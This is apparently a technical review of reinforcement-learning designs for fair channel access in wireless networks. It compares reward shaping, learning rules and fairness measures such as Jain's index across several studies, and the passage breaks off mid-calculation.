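Zhao and Dai simulated 100 agents over ten million slots. For every number of idle actions they tried, Jain's index was 0.01, the value for a monopoly.

A learning rate of exactly 1 is the exception, because the estimate then equals the most recent reward and one collision resets it to 0. *Intelligent Random Access for Next-Generation IoT Networks* (Dai, 2026) gives the throughput for a very large L as n/(2n − 1), or about one half in a large network. When the other agents rarely transmit, the holder keeps the channel until one of them interrupts it. The channel then stays idle for about as long as the holder had it, until some agent transmits alone, so it is idle about half the time.

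### Why the shared reward locks in as well

MTOA-G locks in even more firmly under the total-throughput reward, although every agent gains from any success and this common interest might be expected to make the agents behave more fairly.

If s is again 0.5 and A is the first to succeed, A's estimate for transmitting rises to 0.5. Every other agent was idle in that slot and also receives a reward of 1, so its estimate for the idle action it picked rises to 0.5 too. In the next slot every agent repeats its action, A succeeds again, and all these estimates rise to 0.75. Nobody collides with A from then on. Throughput is 1 regardless of L, and Jain's index is again 1/n.

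The silent agents in MTOA-L have not settled on an action and occasionally interrupt the holder. In MTOA-G, they have received a reward for silence and stop transmitting altogether. Turn-taking would earn them the same reward, but a bandit has no cue for it and no reason to search for it, since its current action already brings the maximum reward.

### Two ways of making agents forget

Zhao and Dai fixed each learner by resetting its estimates to 0 from time to time. For the own-success reward, they added a threshold. When an estimate falls to the threshold or below, the agent resets it to 0 and goes back to choosing at random.

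Suppose the threshold is 0.1, s is 0.5, and A has held the channel long enough for its estimate to be close to 1. Successive collisions take the estimate to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The fourth value is below the threshold, so four failures in a row end the hold. In general, the number of failures needed is

log(threshold / current estimate) / log(1 − s), rounded up to a whole number

An agent that has succeeded only once starts from a value of 0.5 and lasts for three failures. A success between collisions restores much of the lost value, so scattered interruptions rarely end a hold. If the other agents together interrupt one slot in ten, the chance that the next two slots both have collisions is 1 in 100, and the chance that the next four all do is 1 in 10,000. Small changes in the threshold or the learning rate can therefore make holds many times longer.

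If the threshold is as high as the learning rate, agents no longer hold the channel. With both at 0.5, the first success raises an agent's estimate to 0.5 and the agent immediately resets it. The agent therefore never acts on what it has learned, and always transmits with probability 1/(L + 1). At L = n − 1, this is slotted Aloha with the best common rate. Consistent with this, Zhao and Dai's simulations showed throughput near 1/e and a Jain's index close to 1.

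The threshold does not help with the shared reward, because it relies on failures to lower the holder's estimate, and in MTOA-G the silent agents never cause any. All the estimates in use keep rising towards 1. Zhao and Dai therefore gave these agents a counter. Each agent counts the slots in which its estimate has been positive, and resets the estimate to 0 when the count reaches a fixed number H. All the agents start counting at the first success, so they also reset together. One agent sends H packets in a row, and then all the agents compete again.

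An earlier design by Peng and Dai relied on random exploration instead. According to Zhao and Dai, this improved fairness but reduced throughput much more than the threshold did at the same level of fairness. Random transmissions keep disrupting the holder, while a reset reduces throughput only when the channel changes hands.

In both repaired versions, the agents share the channel because the designer makes them forget, not because any of them learns to give way. After each reset, the same process starts again and a new lucky agent takes over for a while.

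### What fairness costs

Zhao and Dai required Jain's index to be at least 0.99 over a window of ten million slots. The table shows the highest throughput under this fairness requirement.

| Agents | Own-success reward with threshold | Total-throughput reward with periodic reset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.915 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.747 | 0.983 |

Zhao and Dai obtained these figures from queueing theory, which studies how customers wait for a server. Here the channel is the server, and each agent has its own queue of packets. They tracked the packet at the front of a queue. In MTOA-L, an agent transmits that packet with probability 1 until the packet has failed a number of times set by the threshold and learning rate, and afterwards with probability 1/(L + 1). In older models, a packet has the same chance of success at every stage. That assumption fails here because the current holder's packets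 nearly always get through, while other agents' packets are almost always blocked. Zhao and Dai therefore used a separate success probability for each situation and solved for mutually consistent values.

A rough version of the calculation reproduces most of their result. Let r be the probability that at least one of the other agents transmits in a slot, and suppose two failures in a row end a hold. A hold then lasts about 1/r² slots, and the agents need about 1/r slots after it to produce the next success. Collisions spoil a fraction r of the slots within a hold, and the gaps between holds add a loss of about the same size. The network therefore wastes about 2r slots for every successful one, and throughput is about 1/(1 + 2r). Throughput approaches 1 as the silent agents' attempts become rarer.

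Rare attempts also make holds longer, which hurts fairness within any fixed window. If each agent gets K holds of random length on average, Jain's index is about 1/(1 + 2/K). An index of 0.99 requires K to be about 200. For 100 agents, that means 20,000 holds in ten million slots, or 500 slots per hold. Setting 1/r² to 500 gives r = 0.045, and throughput comes to about 0.92. Dai's slides express the same relation as a single formula, where λ is the throughput, t the number of slots in the window and n the number of agents:

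J ≈ 1 / (1 + 8n / ((1/λ − 1)² t))

For 1,000 agents the formula gives 0.78, somewhat above Zhao and Dai's 0.747. The approximation assumes that r is small, but with so many agents the holds have to be short and r is about 0.14.

Ending a hold after exactly two failures gives the best compromise between throughput and fairness. If a single failure ends a hold, throughput can't rise much above one half. If three or more are needed, the throughput limit is still 1, the same as with two, but the holds vary more in length and fairness suffers. Zhao and Dai therefore recommend choosing the threshold and learning rate so that exactly two failures are needed. A learning rate of 0.9 with a threshold of 0.05 meets this condition, since the estimate falls from 1 to 0.1 after the first failure and to 0.01 after the second.

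The same reasoning explains why the shared version does better. All holds have the same length, so only the number of holds per agent varies, and an index of 0.99 requires about 100 holds each instead of 200. With 100 agents, each hold can last about 1,000 slots without interruption, and with L = n − 1 the agents waste only about 1.7 slots before the next one starts. Throughput is 1,000 divided by 1,001.7, or 0.998. In the own-success version, the silent agents must make random attempts often enough to end holds and start new ones quickly, but rarely enough not to disrupt them. In the shared version the counter ends the holds, so the agents can compete at the ideal rate.

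The table compares two combinations of reward and repair, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Without repair, both rewards produced the same monopoly. The shared version also requires more from the network, since every agent must hear every acknowledgement, and choosing the best L for it requires knowing how many agents there are.

Agents can also wait a long time between turns even when the index over ten million slots is 0.99. If 100 agents each hold the channel for 1,000 slots at a time, an agent's turns are 100,000 slots apart on average. With one-millisecond slots, that is 100 seconds, in a window of nearly three hours. In any ten seconds, only about ten of the 100 agents would send anything.

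### One reward and four learning rules

Zhao and Dai's two learners have different rewards but nearly the same learning rule. Szczech and colleagues compare agents that all have the same reward, which is +1 for a success, 0 for idling and −1 for a collision. Each agent has only one idle action.

The first two learners use Thompson sampling. For each action, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the average reward, which starts wide and narrows as results come in. In each slot it draws a random value from each distribution and takes the action with the higher draw. The discrete version estimates how likely each of the three possible rewards is. The continuous version treats the reward as a number that varies around a mean and gradually discounts old results.

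The other two choose actions with explicit probabilities. EXP3 gives each action a weight and chooses in proportion to the weights, plus a little uniform randomness. After each slot it raises or lowers the weight of the action taken. The softmax learner in this study, a gradient bandit, keeps a numerical preference for each action, which goes up when the reward is above a recent average and down when it is below. Szczech and colleagues call the softmax version SALSA, short for Softmax ALOHA Learning for Shared Access.

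Szczech and colleagues first used an automated search to find the parameters that gave each rule the best combination of throughput and fairness in networks of 5 and 20 agents. They kept those parameters for all network sizes. They then simulated every setting five times, for 30,000 slots each time, and measured throughput over the last tenth of the slots.

| Learning rule | Network throughput | Transmission probabilities learned by ten agents |
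|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, discrete | Close to 1 at every network size | As few as one agent near 1, the rest near 0 |
| Thompson sampling, continuous | About 0.92 with 5 agents, much lower with 15, then below the two rules that share | A few agents near 1, the rest near 0 |
| EXP3 | Close to 1/e in large networks | Nearly equal |
| Softmax (SALSA) | Close to 1/e in large networks | Nearly equal, with slightly less spread than EXP3 |

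Both kinds of Thompson sampling led to monopoly or near-monopoly, while the other two rules led to equal sharing. The reward was the same in every case, so it alone can't have determined the outcome. Jain's fairness index for SALSA stayed above 0.93. SALSA also worked on a noisy channel, where agents can't tell a transmission error from a collision. Throughput fell only in proportion to the share of packets lost to noise, and learning took no longer.

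Continuous Thompson sampling had low throughput in larger networks, which shows that a channel can be used inefficiently even when a few agents dominate it. If two agents both transmit in nearly every slot, they block each other and everyone else. The results also varied widely between runs, perhaps because some ended with one dominant agent and others with several.

Szczech and colleagues also tested MTOA-L on the same simulator. With L = n − 1 and a threshold that prevents holding, it performed about as well as SALSA. With L fixed at 19, it did so only with 20 agents. With L = 300 and holding allowed, throughput was close to 1 at every network size, but fairness dropped drastically. SALSA has the advantage of finding a suitable transmission rate without knowing the number of agents.

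### How a rule keeps or loses its randomness

Agents without memory can share the channel only by transmitting at random, so they can't share it if their learning rule removes that randomness. Thompson sampling is designed to remove it. The agent's beliefs about transmitting and idling narrow roughly with the square root of the number of observations. Once the two beliefs no longer overlap, the agent takes the same action in practically every slot.

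On a shared channel, this process turns early luck into a fixed difference between agents. An agent with a few lucky successes transmits more, which causes more collisions for the others and reinforces its belief that transmitting is worthwhile. An agent with a run of collisions transmits less. Since it learns about transmitting only by doing so, it rarely tests its low estimate of the reward for transmitting. Meanwhile, it keeps observing a reward of exactly 0 for idling and grows more certain of that value.

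Discounting old results slows the loss. Szczech and colleagues included it in the continuous version to keep the learner from settling on a single action for good. Their setting of 0.96 halves the weight of a result after about 17 discounting steps, so the agent never becomes completely certain. But a successful holder averages a reward near 1, compared with 0 for idling, so its remaining uncertainty does not make it give way often.

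EXP3 and the softmax learner change their probabilities in small steps. These steps explain equal sharing better than EXP3's uniform mixing does, since the mixing guarantees only one transmission in 2,000 slots in the standard form of EXP3 with Szczech and colleagues' parameters. With ten agents near the fair transmission rate, the push that widens one agent's lead is only a ninth as strong as the push that corrects an error they all share. The agents can therefore reach the right overall rate long before small differences between them grow.

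The fair point is still unstable, as game theory predicts. For EXP3, the earlier estimate was that a lead would about triple within 30,000 slots. The same calculation for the standard gradient bandit, with a step size of 0.02 and a temperature of 9.9, suggests that a lead would less than double. This agrees with the slightly smaller spread that Szczech and colleagues saw among the softmax agents. The stability condition for softmax learners with value estimates does not apply directly, because a gradient bandit's preferences can grow without limit and its randomness can eventually disappear. Equal sharing may therefore last a very long time without being the final outcome. A much longer simulation would settle the question.

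If slow learning is what preserves equality, the parameters matter as much as the choice of learning rule. Growth is exponential, so raising an EXP3 agent's exploration factor from 0.001 to 0.01, which also makes its steps ten times larger, would multiply its lead by tens of thousands over the same period, more than enough for a monopoly. Szczech and colleagues chose their parameters partly for fairness, so their experiment shows that softmax and EXP3 can share, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so with other settings. For Thompson sampling, the tuning strengthens the evidence that a few agents take control, because this happened even with parameters chosen partly for fairness.

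Deep learners can preserve randomness in other ways. In *KISS*, each agent adds random noise to the weights of its neural network before every decision and learns how much noise to use for each weight. In one run, all five agents developed nearly the same pattern of noise although they trained separately.

The reward still matters in the successful cases because it sets the rate at which equal agents would transmit, while the learning rule helps determine whether they stay equal. With a collision penalty equal to the value of a success, the fair equilibrium for a large network has a throughput of about 0.35, close to 1/e.

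### Other actions and other networks

The set of actions can matter as much as the rule. ALOHA-Q, an older learner that both Szczech and colleagues and the *KISS* experiments used for comparison, divides time into repeating cycles of slots. Each agent learns which slot to use, with a reward of +1 for a success and −1 for a collision. It transmits only once per cycle, so it cannot monopolise the channel even if doing so would earn more reward. In the *KISS* experiments, agents with a full queue and a cycle of exactly the right length reached a throughput of 1 with perfectly equal shares. With 15 agents and only ten slots per cycle, throughput was about 0.6. An own-success reward can therefore lead to turn-taking if the designer supplies a cycle of the right length.

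Research on Wi-Fi offers further evidence about learning rules, although the learners there make a different decision. Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Spatial Reuse Optimization in Wi-Fi*, simulated two neighbouring networks, each trying to raise its own throughput. Each network chose its transmission power and how strong a neighbour's signal had to be before it waited. In one layout, the best joint choice was for both to lower their power and ignore each other's weaker signals so they could transmit at the same time.

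Agents that repeated their best action, apart from some random exploration, got stuck at high power and did no better than networks with the standard fixed settings. Under a second rule, regret matching, agents compare each action they take with what another action would have earned in the same circumstances. With this rule, the two networks found the better settings and averaged more than 80 megabits per second. Both rules did well in a layout where the aggressive choice was also the best joint choice.

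This comparison doesn't isolate the learning rule either. Regret matching needs an estimate of what the untried actions would have earned, and Wilhelmi and colleagues' estimate lowers the value of any setting that would starve the neighbour. This gave the agents a measure of fairness that the simpler learners lacked. The estimate also requires knowledge of signal strengths, which an agent on a plain slotted channel doesn't have.

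Settling on one action is not always harmful. In an earlier Wi-Fi simulation, *Collaborative Spatial Reuse in Wireless Networks via Selfish Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017), Thompson sampling again clearly favored a single action, while EXP3 and two other rules kept using many actions with similar probabilities. All four still came close to the proportionally fair throughput, and Thompson sampling had the most stable results. Those networks could choose among three frequency channels. An agent could therefore settle on one action without silencing all the others, whereas on a single slotted channel only one agent can transmit constantly and succeed.

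### How far the bandit results reach

Szczech and colleagues name the main limitation of bandits as their lack of state, which prevents them from taking turns. Agents with memory have more options, and in *KISS* the length of the memory affected fairness in small networks.

Five runs per setting are also too few to detect rare outcomes reliably. If a rule led to monopoly in one run out of ten, there would be a 59 per cent chance of seeing no monopoly in five runs. The pattern is consistent across network sizes, so the main difference between the rules is unlikely to be due to luck, but the results don't give reliable probabilities for each outcome.

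Both studies assume a fixed set of agents that always have a packet to send. Zhao and Dai's unrepaired own-success learner depends heavily on this assumption. If the holder's queue briefly emptied, another agent could succeed and raise its estimate above 0. When the first agent had packets again, both would transmit and collide in every slot. Their estimates would shrink but never reach 0, so no agent would get a packet through as long as both had packets to send.

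## Experiments that change an agent's individual reward

Szczech and colleagues held the reward fixed and found that the learning rule determined whether bandits shared the channel. Two other studies changed the reward and used deep learners with memory. In both, each agent still learns alone, and its reward depends only on what it can count itself, such as its recent transmissions and the time it has spent waiting.

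### One agent on every band

Zhang and colleagues started from a standard deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) and the common reward of 3 for a success, −1 for a collision and 0 for idling. In each slot, an agent either idles or transmits on one of several frequency bands, each a separate channel. Throughput is the average over the bands.

Ten agents on one band ended with a throughput of 1.00 and a Jain's index of 0.10, and nine agents on two bands with 1.00 and 0.22. Both index values are exactly what results if one agent permanently occupies each band and the rest stay silent. The same pattern gives the reported index in eight of the other ten settings. The index values in the remaining two, 0.75 for five agents on four bands and 0.50 for two agents on two bands, are lower than full use of the bands allows, so they are probably misprints. Zhang and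 colleagues ran each setting only once, but chance is unlikely to have produced such a regular pattern.

### Making repeated success less valuable

Their replacement is called Fair Share Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). Its reward uses a weight w, between 0 and 1, that measures how much the agent has recently used the band. A transmission in the previous slot adds 1/2 to w, one in the slot before that adds 1/4, and so on over 16 slots. Zhang and colleagues describe w as a measure of recent successes, but their formula counts collisions too, so it really measures recent attempts. On a single band, the agent receives

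- 0.096 × (1 − w) for a success
- −1.06 × w for a collision
- 0.0516 for idling, or −0.06 if it was also silent in all of the previous 16 slots

The table works out these rewards for three histories.

| The agent's last 16 slots | Success | Collision | Idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent throughout | 0.096 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Transmitted in every second slot, and its turn is next | 0.064 | −0.35 | 0.052 |
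| Transmitted in every slot | about 0 | −1.06 | 0.052 |

A monopolist gets almost nothing for another success and 0.052 for idling, so it does better to pause even if no other agent wants the channel. An agent that has long been silent loses 0.06 by idling and nothing by colliding, so it does better to transmit. Under the common reward, the collision penalty protects the monopolist by discouraging newcomers. Under this reward, when the two collide, the monopolist loses 1.06 and the newcomer loses nothing. But the failed attempt raises the newcomer's w to 1/2, so it would lose 0.53 if it collided again in the next slot.

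With this reward, ten agents on one band reached a Jain's index of 0.91 and nine agents on two bands reached 0.63, both with a throughput of 0.97. Averaged over the twelve settings, throughput was 3.65 per cent lower than with the standard learner. Each cell below gives Jain's index and then throughput. The middle column is for FSRL agents without the slot counter they normally use as a clock.

| Setting | Standard learner and reward | FSRL without clock | FSRL |
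|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 1 band | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.48, 0.41 | 0.91, 0.97 |
| 6 agents, 1 band | 0.17, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.43 | 0.71, 0.99 |
| 9 agents, 2 bands | 0.22, 1.00 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.63, 0.97 |
| 10 agents, 5 bands | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| 6 agents, 5 bands | 0.83, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.59 | 0.94, 0.87 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the result for ten agents on one band is 89 per cent fairer. This understates the change because they divide the gain by the new value. The index rose ninefold. The result for nine agents on two bands is more modest, with an index of 0.63, which is what they would score if between five and six of them shared everything equally and the rest got nothing.

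### Three changes at once

The improvement can't be credited to the reward alone, because FSRL also changes the learner and what it observes. The new network estimates the whole range of possible future rewards for an action, whereas a standard network estimates only the average. Early in training, it gives extra weight to the better outcomes in that range, so that agents don't stop transmitting after a burst of collisions. It also makes smaller updates after disappointing results that probably came from other agents' exploration. Both features could keep a starved agent trying to transmit, which is also the new reward's purpose.

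The clock was the only component that Zhang and colleagues removed by itself. They did not test the standard learner with the new reward, or the new learner with the standard reward. With ten agents on one band and no clock, no agent monopolized the band, but throughput was 0.41, close to the 0.39 that ten agents can reach by transmitting at random. In that run, the new reward and network together were enough to break up the monopoly, and the clock made orderly turns possible.

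The formula also suggests that the agents' behaviour did not follow from the reward alone. Two agents that alternate on one band each earn about 0.058 per slot. If each transmitted in only every third slot, each would earn 0.062 and a third of the slots would be empty. A pair that maximised its reward would therefore waste capacity, yet throughput was at least 0.86 in all 54 networks that Zhang and colleagues simulated, including the one with two agents and one band.

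When there are several bands, the reward for a success includes a further bonus for spreading transmissions across them. On two bands the bonus is at most 0.124, and it grows with the agent's own transmission rate. An agent that switches bands in every slot could earn about 0.19 per success, far more than it would get by idling. The bonus may help explain why settings with two bands were among the least fair, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ten agents on five bands had a larger bonus and shared perfectly. The printed formula also scales the bonus by the highest value among all agents, which an agent couldn't know without information about the others. The bonus is zero on a single band, so it doesn't affect the single-band results.

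Relying on single runs is a bigger problem for FSRL than for the baseline, because FSRL's results are less regular. Six agents on one band shared less equally than ten did, and the six shared more equally without the clock. Either result could be a real effect or chance variation in a single run.

### Removing one part of the reward at a time

*KISS* offers a cleaner test because its experiments kept the learner fixed and removed one part of the reward at a time, with five runs per setting. Idle agents can detect whether the channel was empty, carried a packet or had a collision. This gives them more information than Zhang and colleagues' agents have, but their reward still depends only on their own situation.

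| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Success | 1 |
| Collision | −1 |
| Idling with packets waiting, for up to about 25 slots in a row | 0 |
| Idling with packets waiting, for longer | Falls steadily to −1 over the next 25 slots |
| Idling with an empty queue | 0.5 |
| Transmitting with an empty queue | −0.5 |

The point at which the waiting penalty begins varies randomly around 25. This probably helps keep agents that fell silent together from trying again at the same time.

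With the complete reward and full queues, throughput was about 0.4 and fairness was high at every network size. The agents' transmission probability stayed close to 1/n, the best rate when all n agents use the same one, although no agent was given n. They did not learn to take turns. The table shows what happened when one part of the reward was missing.

| Part removed | Throughput | Jain's index |
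|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | Near zero with 25 or more agents | Below 0.2 at all sizes |
| Waiting penalty | About 0.85 with 35 agents, up from 0.35 | Below 0.1 with 30 or more agents |
| Empty-queue terms, in light traffic | 0.18, up from 0.10 | 0.38 with 40 agents, down from 0.9 |

Without the collision penalty, agents are still penalized for long waits but not for failed attempts. The collapse in large networks matches what game theory predicts when collisions carry no penalty. The low index is harder to interpret in the larger networks, because throughput there was so close to zero that a few packets getting through by chance would determine it.

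The waiting penalty offsets the collision penalty's other effect, which is to discourage challenges to a monopolist.

### Why a penalty for waiting protects others

A monopolist never waits, so the waiting penalty doesn't lower its reward directly. The penalty works by changing what the starved agents do.

Suppose one agent transmits in every slot. Without a waiting penalty, a rival does best to stay silent. With the penalty, a rival that stays silent soon loses 1 unit of reward per slot. A failed attempt also loses it 1 unit, but resets the waiting count and gives it about 25 slots without a waiting penalty. The rival therefore does best to try about once every 25 slots, losing an average of roughly 0.04 units per slot.

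Each attempt also destroys one of the monopolist's packets. If nine rivals try independently at this rate, they spoil about 30 per cent of its slots and lower its average reward from 1 to about 0.4, so holding the channel is still worthwhile. The monopolist breaks even with about 17 rivals. With 34, about three quarters of its packets collide and its average reward is about −0.5, so it would do better to transmit less.

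FSRL penalizes lasting silence, but a blocked agent can avoid the penalty by transmitting once every 17 slots, whether or not the packet arrives. Both rewards therefore lead starved agents to keep testing the channel at a rate the designer chose in advance.

Not every learner needs a waiting penalty to share the channel. When queues are always full, the *KISS* reward without its waiting penalty is identical to the one Szczech and colleagues used. Under that reward, their softmax bandits shared the channel equally, but their Thompson sampling bandits did not. The deep learners in *KISS* behaved more like Thompson sampling, so the experiment shows only that the penalty made the difference for them.

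### Agents with nothing to send

The empty-queue terms address the separate problem of agents transmitting when they have no packets to send. If an agent with an empty queue gets 0 both for idling and for transmitting into a free slot, only the risk of a collision discourages it from transmitting. That risk is small in light traffic, so the agent has little reason to stay idle, and its useless transmissions block agents that do have packets. With the terms in place, idling earns one point more than an empty transmission without a collision.

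The rise in throughput from 0.10 to 0.18 is misleading. The agents together generated packets for at most a tenth of the slots, so the additional successful transmissions can't all have carried data. The throughput measure apparently includes any transmission that doesn't collide.

This ablation shows that an agent needs an incentive to stay off the channel once its own demand is met. The reward was enough to teach this, since performance hardly changed when the *KISS* experiments added a fixed rule against transmitting with an empty queue. The ablation does not test monopolies among agents with full queues, because the empty-queue terms never apply to them.

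Another fixed rule required agents to hear an idle slot before they could transmit, which adds at least one empty slot to every success. The rule considerably reduced throughput and, with more than 20 agents, also reduced fairness.

### Memory and an older learner

*KISS* agents normally see the last ten slots. In one test they saw only the latest slot, along with their current waiting and retransmission counts. Networks of five and ten agents then had higher throughput but much lower fairness. With 15 or more agents, the short memory made little difference and sharing was nearly equal.

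The calculation for the waiting penalty suggests a reason. In a large network, the rivals' occasional attempts happen often enough to make a monopoly unprofitable. In a small one they are too rare, so fair sharing needs something more, possibly a record of recent slots. The estimated break-even point of about 17 rivals only roughly matches the observed change between 10 and 15 agents. The test also didn't examine how memory interacts with the random noise in the agents' networks.

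*KISS* also tested a new implementation of DLMA (Deep-reinforcement Learning Multiple Access), a widely cited learner from 2019. It used only the version that aims for throughput, because DLMA's fairness version relies on a central controller. With 15 agents, throughput was still rising after 30,000 slots while fairness was falling. Networks of 2 to 15 agents ended with high throughput and low fairness, and with 20 or more agents, throughput dropped to zero.

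*KISS* attributes DLMA's unfairness to one agent that keeps transmitting while the others idle to avoid collision penalties. That explanation fits poorly with its summary of DLMA, which lists the reward as 1 or 0, without a penalty. If the summary is right, the silent agents may have learned only that transmitting earned them no reward. The lack of a penalty would also help explain the collapse in larger networks, which resembles what happened when *KISS* agents lost their collision penalty. DLMA differs from *KISS* in both learner and reward, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. The comparison does confirm that monopoly also occurs outside Zhang and colleagues' baseline.

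### Diminishing reward for repeated success

The idea of lowering an agent's reward after recent success is older than FSRL. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, borrowed it from economics, where each further unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has many. Their agent adds up its own rewards over a short window and multiplies its next reward by a factor that depends on this sum, I. They compared three versions, each with an adjustable setting τ:

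- an exponential version, in which the reward shrinks by the factor e^(−I/τ)
- a step version, in which the full reward applies until I passes τ, and then 0
- a negative step version, in which the reward becomes −1 once I passes τ

Sun and colleagues tested diminishing rewards in two games on small grids, one about gathering apples and one about catching prey. The stronger agent could move two steps at a time and the weaker agent only one, and each trained its own deep Q-network. The weaker agent obtained considerably more with diminishing rewards, though the total collected tended to fall. The researchers recommend the step version of the reward because it worked over a wider range of settings.

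The effect was weak when apples were scarce. The stronger agent held back only after collecting enough apples within the window, so it rarely held back when apples returned slowly. Sun and colleagues intended this because they wanted stronger agents to keep an advantage.

On a slotted channel, the threshold would cause a different difficulty, because the right value depends on the number of agents. A monopolist succeeds in every slot, so it would always reach the threshold. But suppose a success loses its value once an agent has had eight in the last 16 slots. Two agents can then fill the channel by alternating, and neither has a reason to transmit less. They share equally if they are the only agents, but if there are ten, the other eight get nothing and Jain's index is 0.20. A lower threshold would make room for more agents but waste slots in a small network.

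FSRL reduces this problem by lowering the reward gradually, rewarding idle slots and penalising long silence. It also gives very similar rewards for very different behaviour. An agent that never collides receives an average of 0.058 per slot when transmitting in every second slot, 0.056 when transmitting in every tenth and 0.054 when transmitting in every seventeenth. An agent therefore loses little reward by giving way, but it also gets little guidance about how much of the channel to use.

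The effect of diminishing rewards also depends on every agent using them. In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) simulated four weaker agents and one stronger agent gathering apples. When all five had diminishing rewards, the stronger agent collected 887 apples per episode and each weaker one about 796. When only the stronger agent went back to the ordinary reward, it collected 1,110. An owner who cares only about one device's results would therefore have reason to remove its diminishing reward.

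The weaker agents lost less than one apple each as a result, because in this game most of the apples the stronger agent had been giving up were going uncollected. The 2019 paper's remedy was to subtract a multiple of the defector's gains from the other agents' rewards, which led them to compete with it for apples. With a large enough multiple, the defector collected 870 apples and would have done better to comply. But this remedy requires agents to observe what others collect and recognise which of them is defecting, and Zhang and colleagues' agents could do neither.

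### How far tuned coefficients carry over

Zhang and colleagues tuned their coefficients by trial and error. They acknowledge that a reward tuned this way may fit only the cases it was tuned for, and they address this by using the same coefficients in all 54 networks, which had 2 to 10 agents and 1 to 10 bands. When a jammer occupied one band for part of a run, throughput and fairness stayed high before, during and after the interference. These tests are good evidence that the coefficients work across small networks. But Zhang and colleagues don't report holding any networks out of the tuning, and they changed the exploration settings for the jammer and for one other layout.

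In that layout, agents stand in a line and interfere only with those nearby. Six agents on two bands settled into a pattern without collisions. Two of them transmitted in every slot and the other four in every second slot, which gives a fairness index of 0.89. Four packets arrived per slot, twice as many as two bands could carry if every agent interfered with every other.

An agent's position can also leave it much worse off than its neighbours. In the Wi-Fi simulation of *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025), one access point suffered strong interference, and a shared reward left it starved even though that reward partly accounted for fairness. Adding an individual reward restrained two better-placed access points and gave the third some chances to transmit.

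*KISS* used one set of constants for networks of up to about 40 agents, under full, medium and light traffic. When agents joined or left during a run, throughput dipped briefly and then returned to about 0.4. This is stronger evidence than FSRL's for large and changing networks, though the throughput in *KISS* was much lower.

Even so, both rewards contain assumptions about network size. If 18 or more FSRL agents took perfect turns on one band, each would be silent long enough to be penalised for lasting silence, even though they were sharing equally and without collisions. Zhang and colleagues' largest network had ten agents, and their clock repeats every 16 slots, so they did not test this range.

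In *KISS*, the waiting penalty starts after about 25 slots. If agents transmit at random at the ideal rate of 1/n, each agent will have waited longer than that in about 7 per cent of slots with 10 agents, 53 per cent with 40 and 78 per cent with 100. The penalty would therefore push agents in very large networks to transmit more often than is best. The learner still did well with 40 agents, so it tolerates a considerable mismatch, but these results don't show how much.

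Research on single agents gives another reason to be cautious about tuning rewards. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used an automated search to tune rewards based on needs that events satisfy and that may build up again. The search scored each candidate on three training runs per task. Its three best candidates scored 0.68 to 0.71 in the search, but only 0.50 to 0.60 in ten fresh runs per task. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates that were partly lucky. The scores of the three best candidates from a random search did not drop, so the size of this effect depends on how the search works.

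On a task outside the search, the selected reward worked better for training than the task's own reward, but it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. An earlier reward that Metoyer had adapted to the task by hand solved it in all 20. Similarly, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared 30 choices in the automated design of robot rewards and found that only four clearly helped across tasks. Neither study involved agents competing for a resource, where other learners add another source of variation.

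An individual reward can thus keep starved agents trying to transmit and make monopoly less rewarding, even though it uses no information about the other agents. It can't specify a fair share, because that depends on how many agents want the channel. It has to use a fixed number of slots instead, which suits some networks better than others.

*IRIS* (2026), a design for devices that send data to satellites, compares devices with one another instead of using a fixed limit. A successful device receives full credit only if it ranks high among the waiting devices in both backlog and waiting time. After another device's success, the reward penalises a silent device only if it had waited longer than the sender. The threshold for a long wait therefore adjusts to the number of devices. The comparison requires information about all of them, which *IRIS* obtains by training one shared network centrally.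 After training, each device makes its own decisions and no longer needs the reward.

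## Why rewarding each agent for a fairness index can fail

Unlike the individual rewards tested so far, Jain's index seems to offer a standard of fair sharing that fits any number of agents. It equals 1 under equal sharing, however many agents compete, and it needs no preset waiting time. It also works well for testing agents' behaviour after training. *FairTest* (2026), a method for finding unfairness in teams of trained agents, applies it to each agent's total reward over an episode. A designer might therefore reward each agent both for its own throughput, to encourage it to transmit, and for the index, to encourage it to share.

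Jain's index can be a good measure of fairness but a poor reward. An agent learns from how its reward changes when it changes its own action, and near a monopoly, no single agent's action changes the index much.

The calculations in the next three subsections are original to this report. They assume a full channel, where every slot carries exactly one packet. The n agents' shares then add up to 1, and Jain's index is 1 / (n × the sum of the squared shares).

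### Multiplying the agent's share by the index

Suppose each agent's reward is its own share times Jain's index. If agent A has share x and agent B has the rest, A receives

R(x) = x / (2(x² + (1 − x)²))

The derivative is zero where 2x² = 1, so A does best with a share of about 0.71.

| A's share | Jain's index | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
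| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Agent A receives the same reward whether it monopolizes the channel or all agents share it equally. This holds for any number of agents n, because the reward is the agent's share times the fairness index, which is 1 × 1/n for a monopolist and 1/n × 1 under equal sharing. If the other agents split the remainder evenly, A's reward is highest when its share is 1/√n. With ten agents, that share is 0.32, more than three times the equal share, and it raises A's reward from 0.10 to 0.21.

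If the two agents alternate and A also transmits in one of B's slots, the packets collide, A gains nothing and the index falls, so equal turn-taking is an equilibrium under this reward. But many learners transmit less after collisions, and every slot that B gives up raises A's reward until A has 71 per cent of the channel.

### Adding the index to the agent's share

The more usual form is a sum, in which the agent receives its own share plus λ times the index. The weight λ sets how much equality counts. A monopolist receives 1 + λ/n, and an agent with an equal share receives 1/n + λ. The difference between them is

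(1 − λ)(1 − 1/n)

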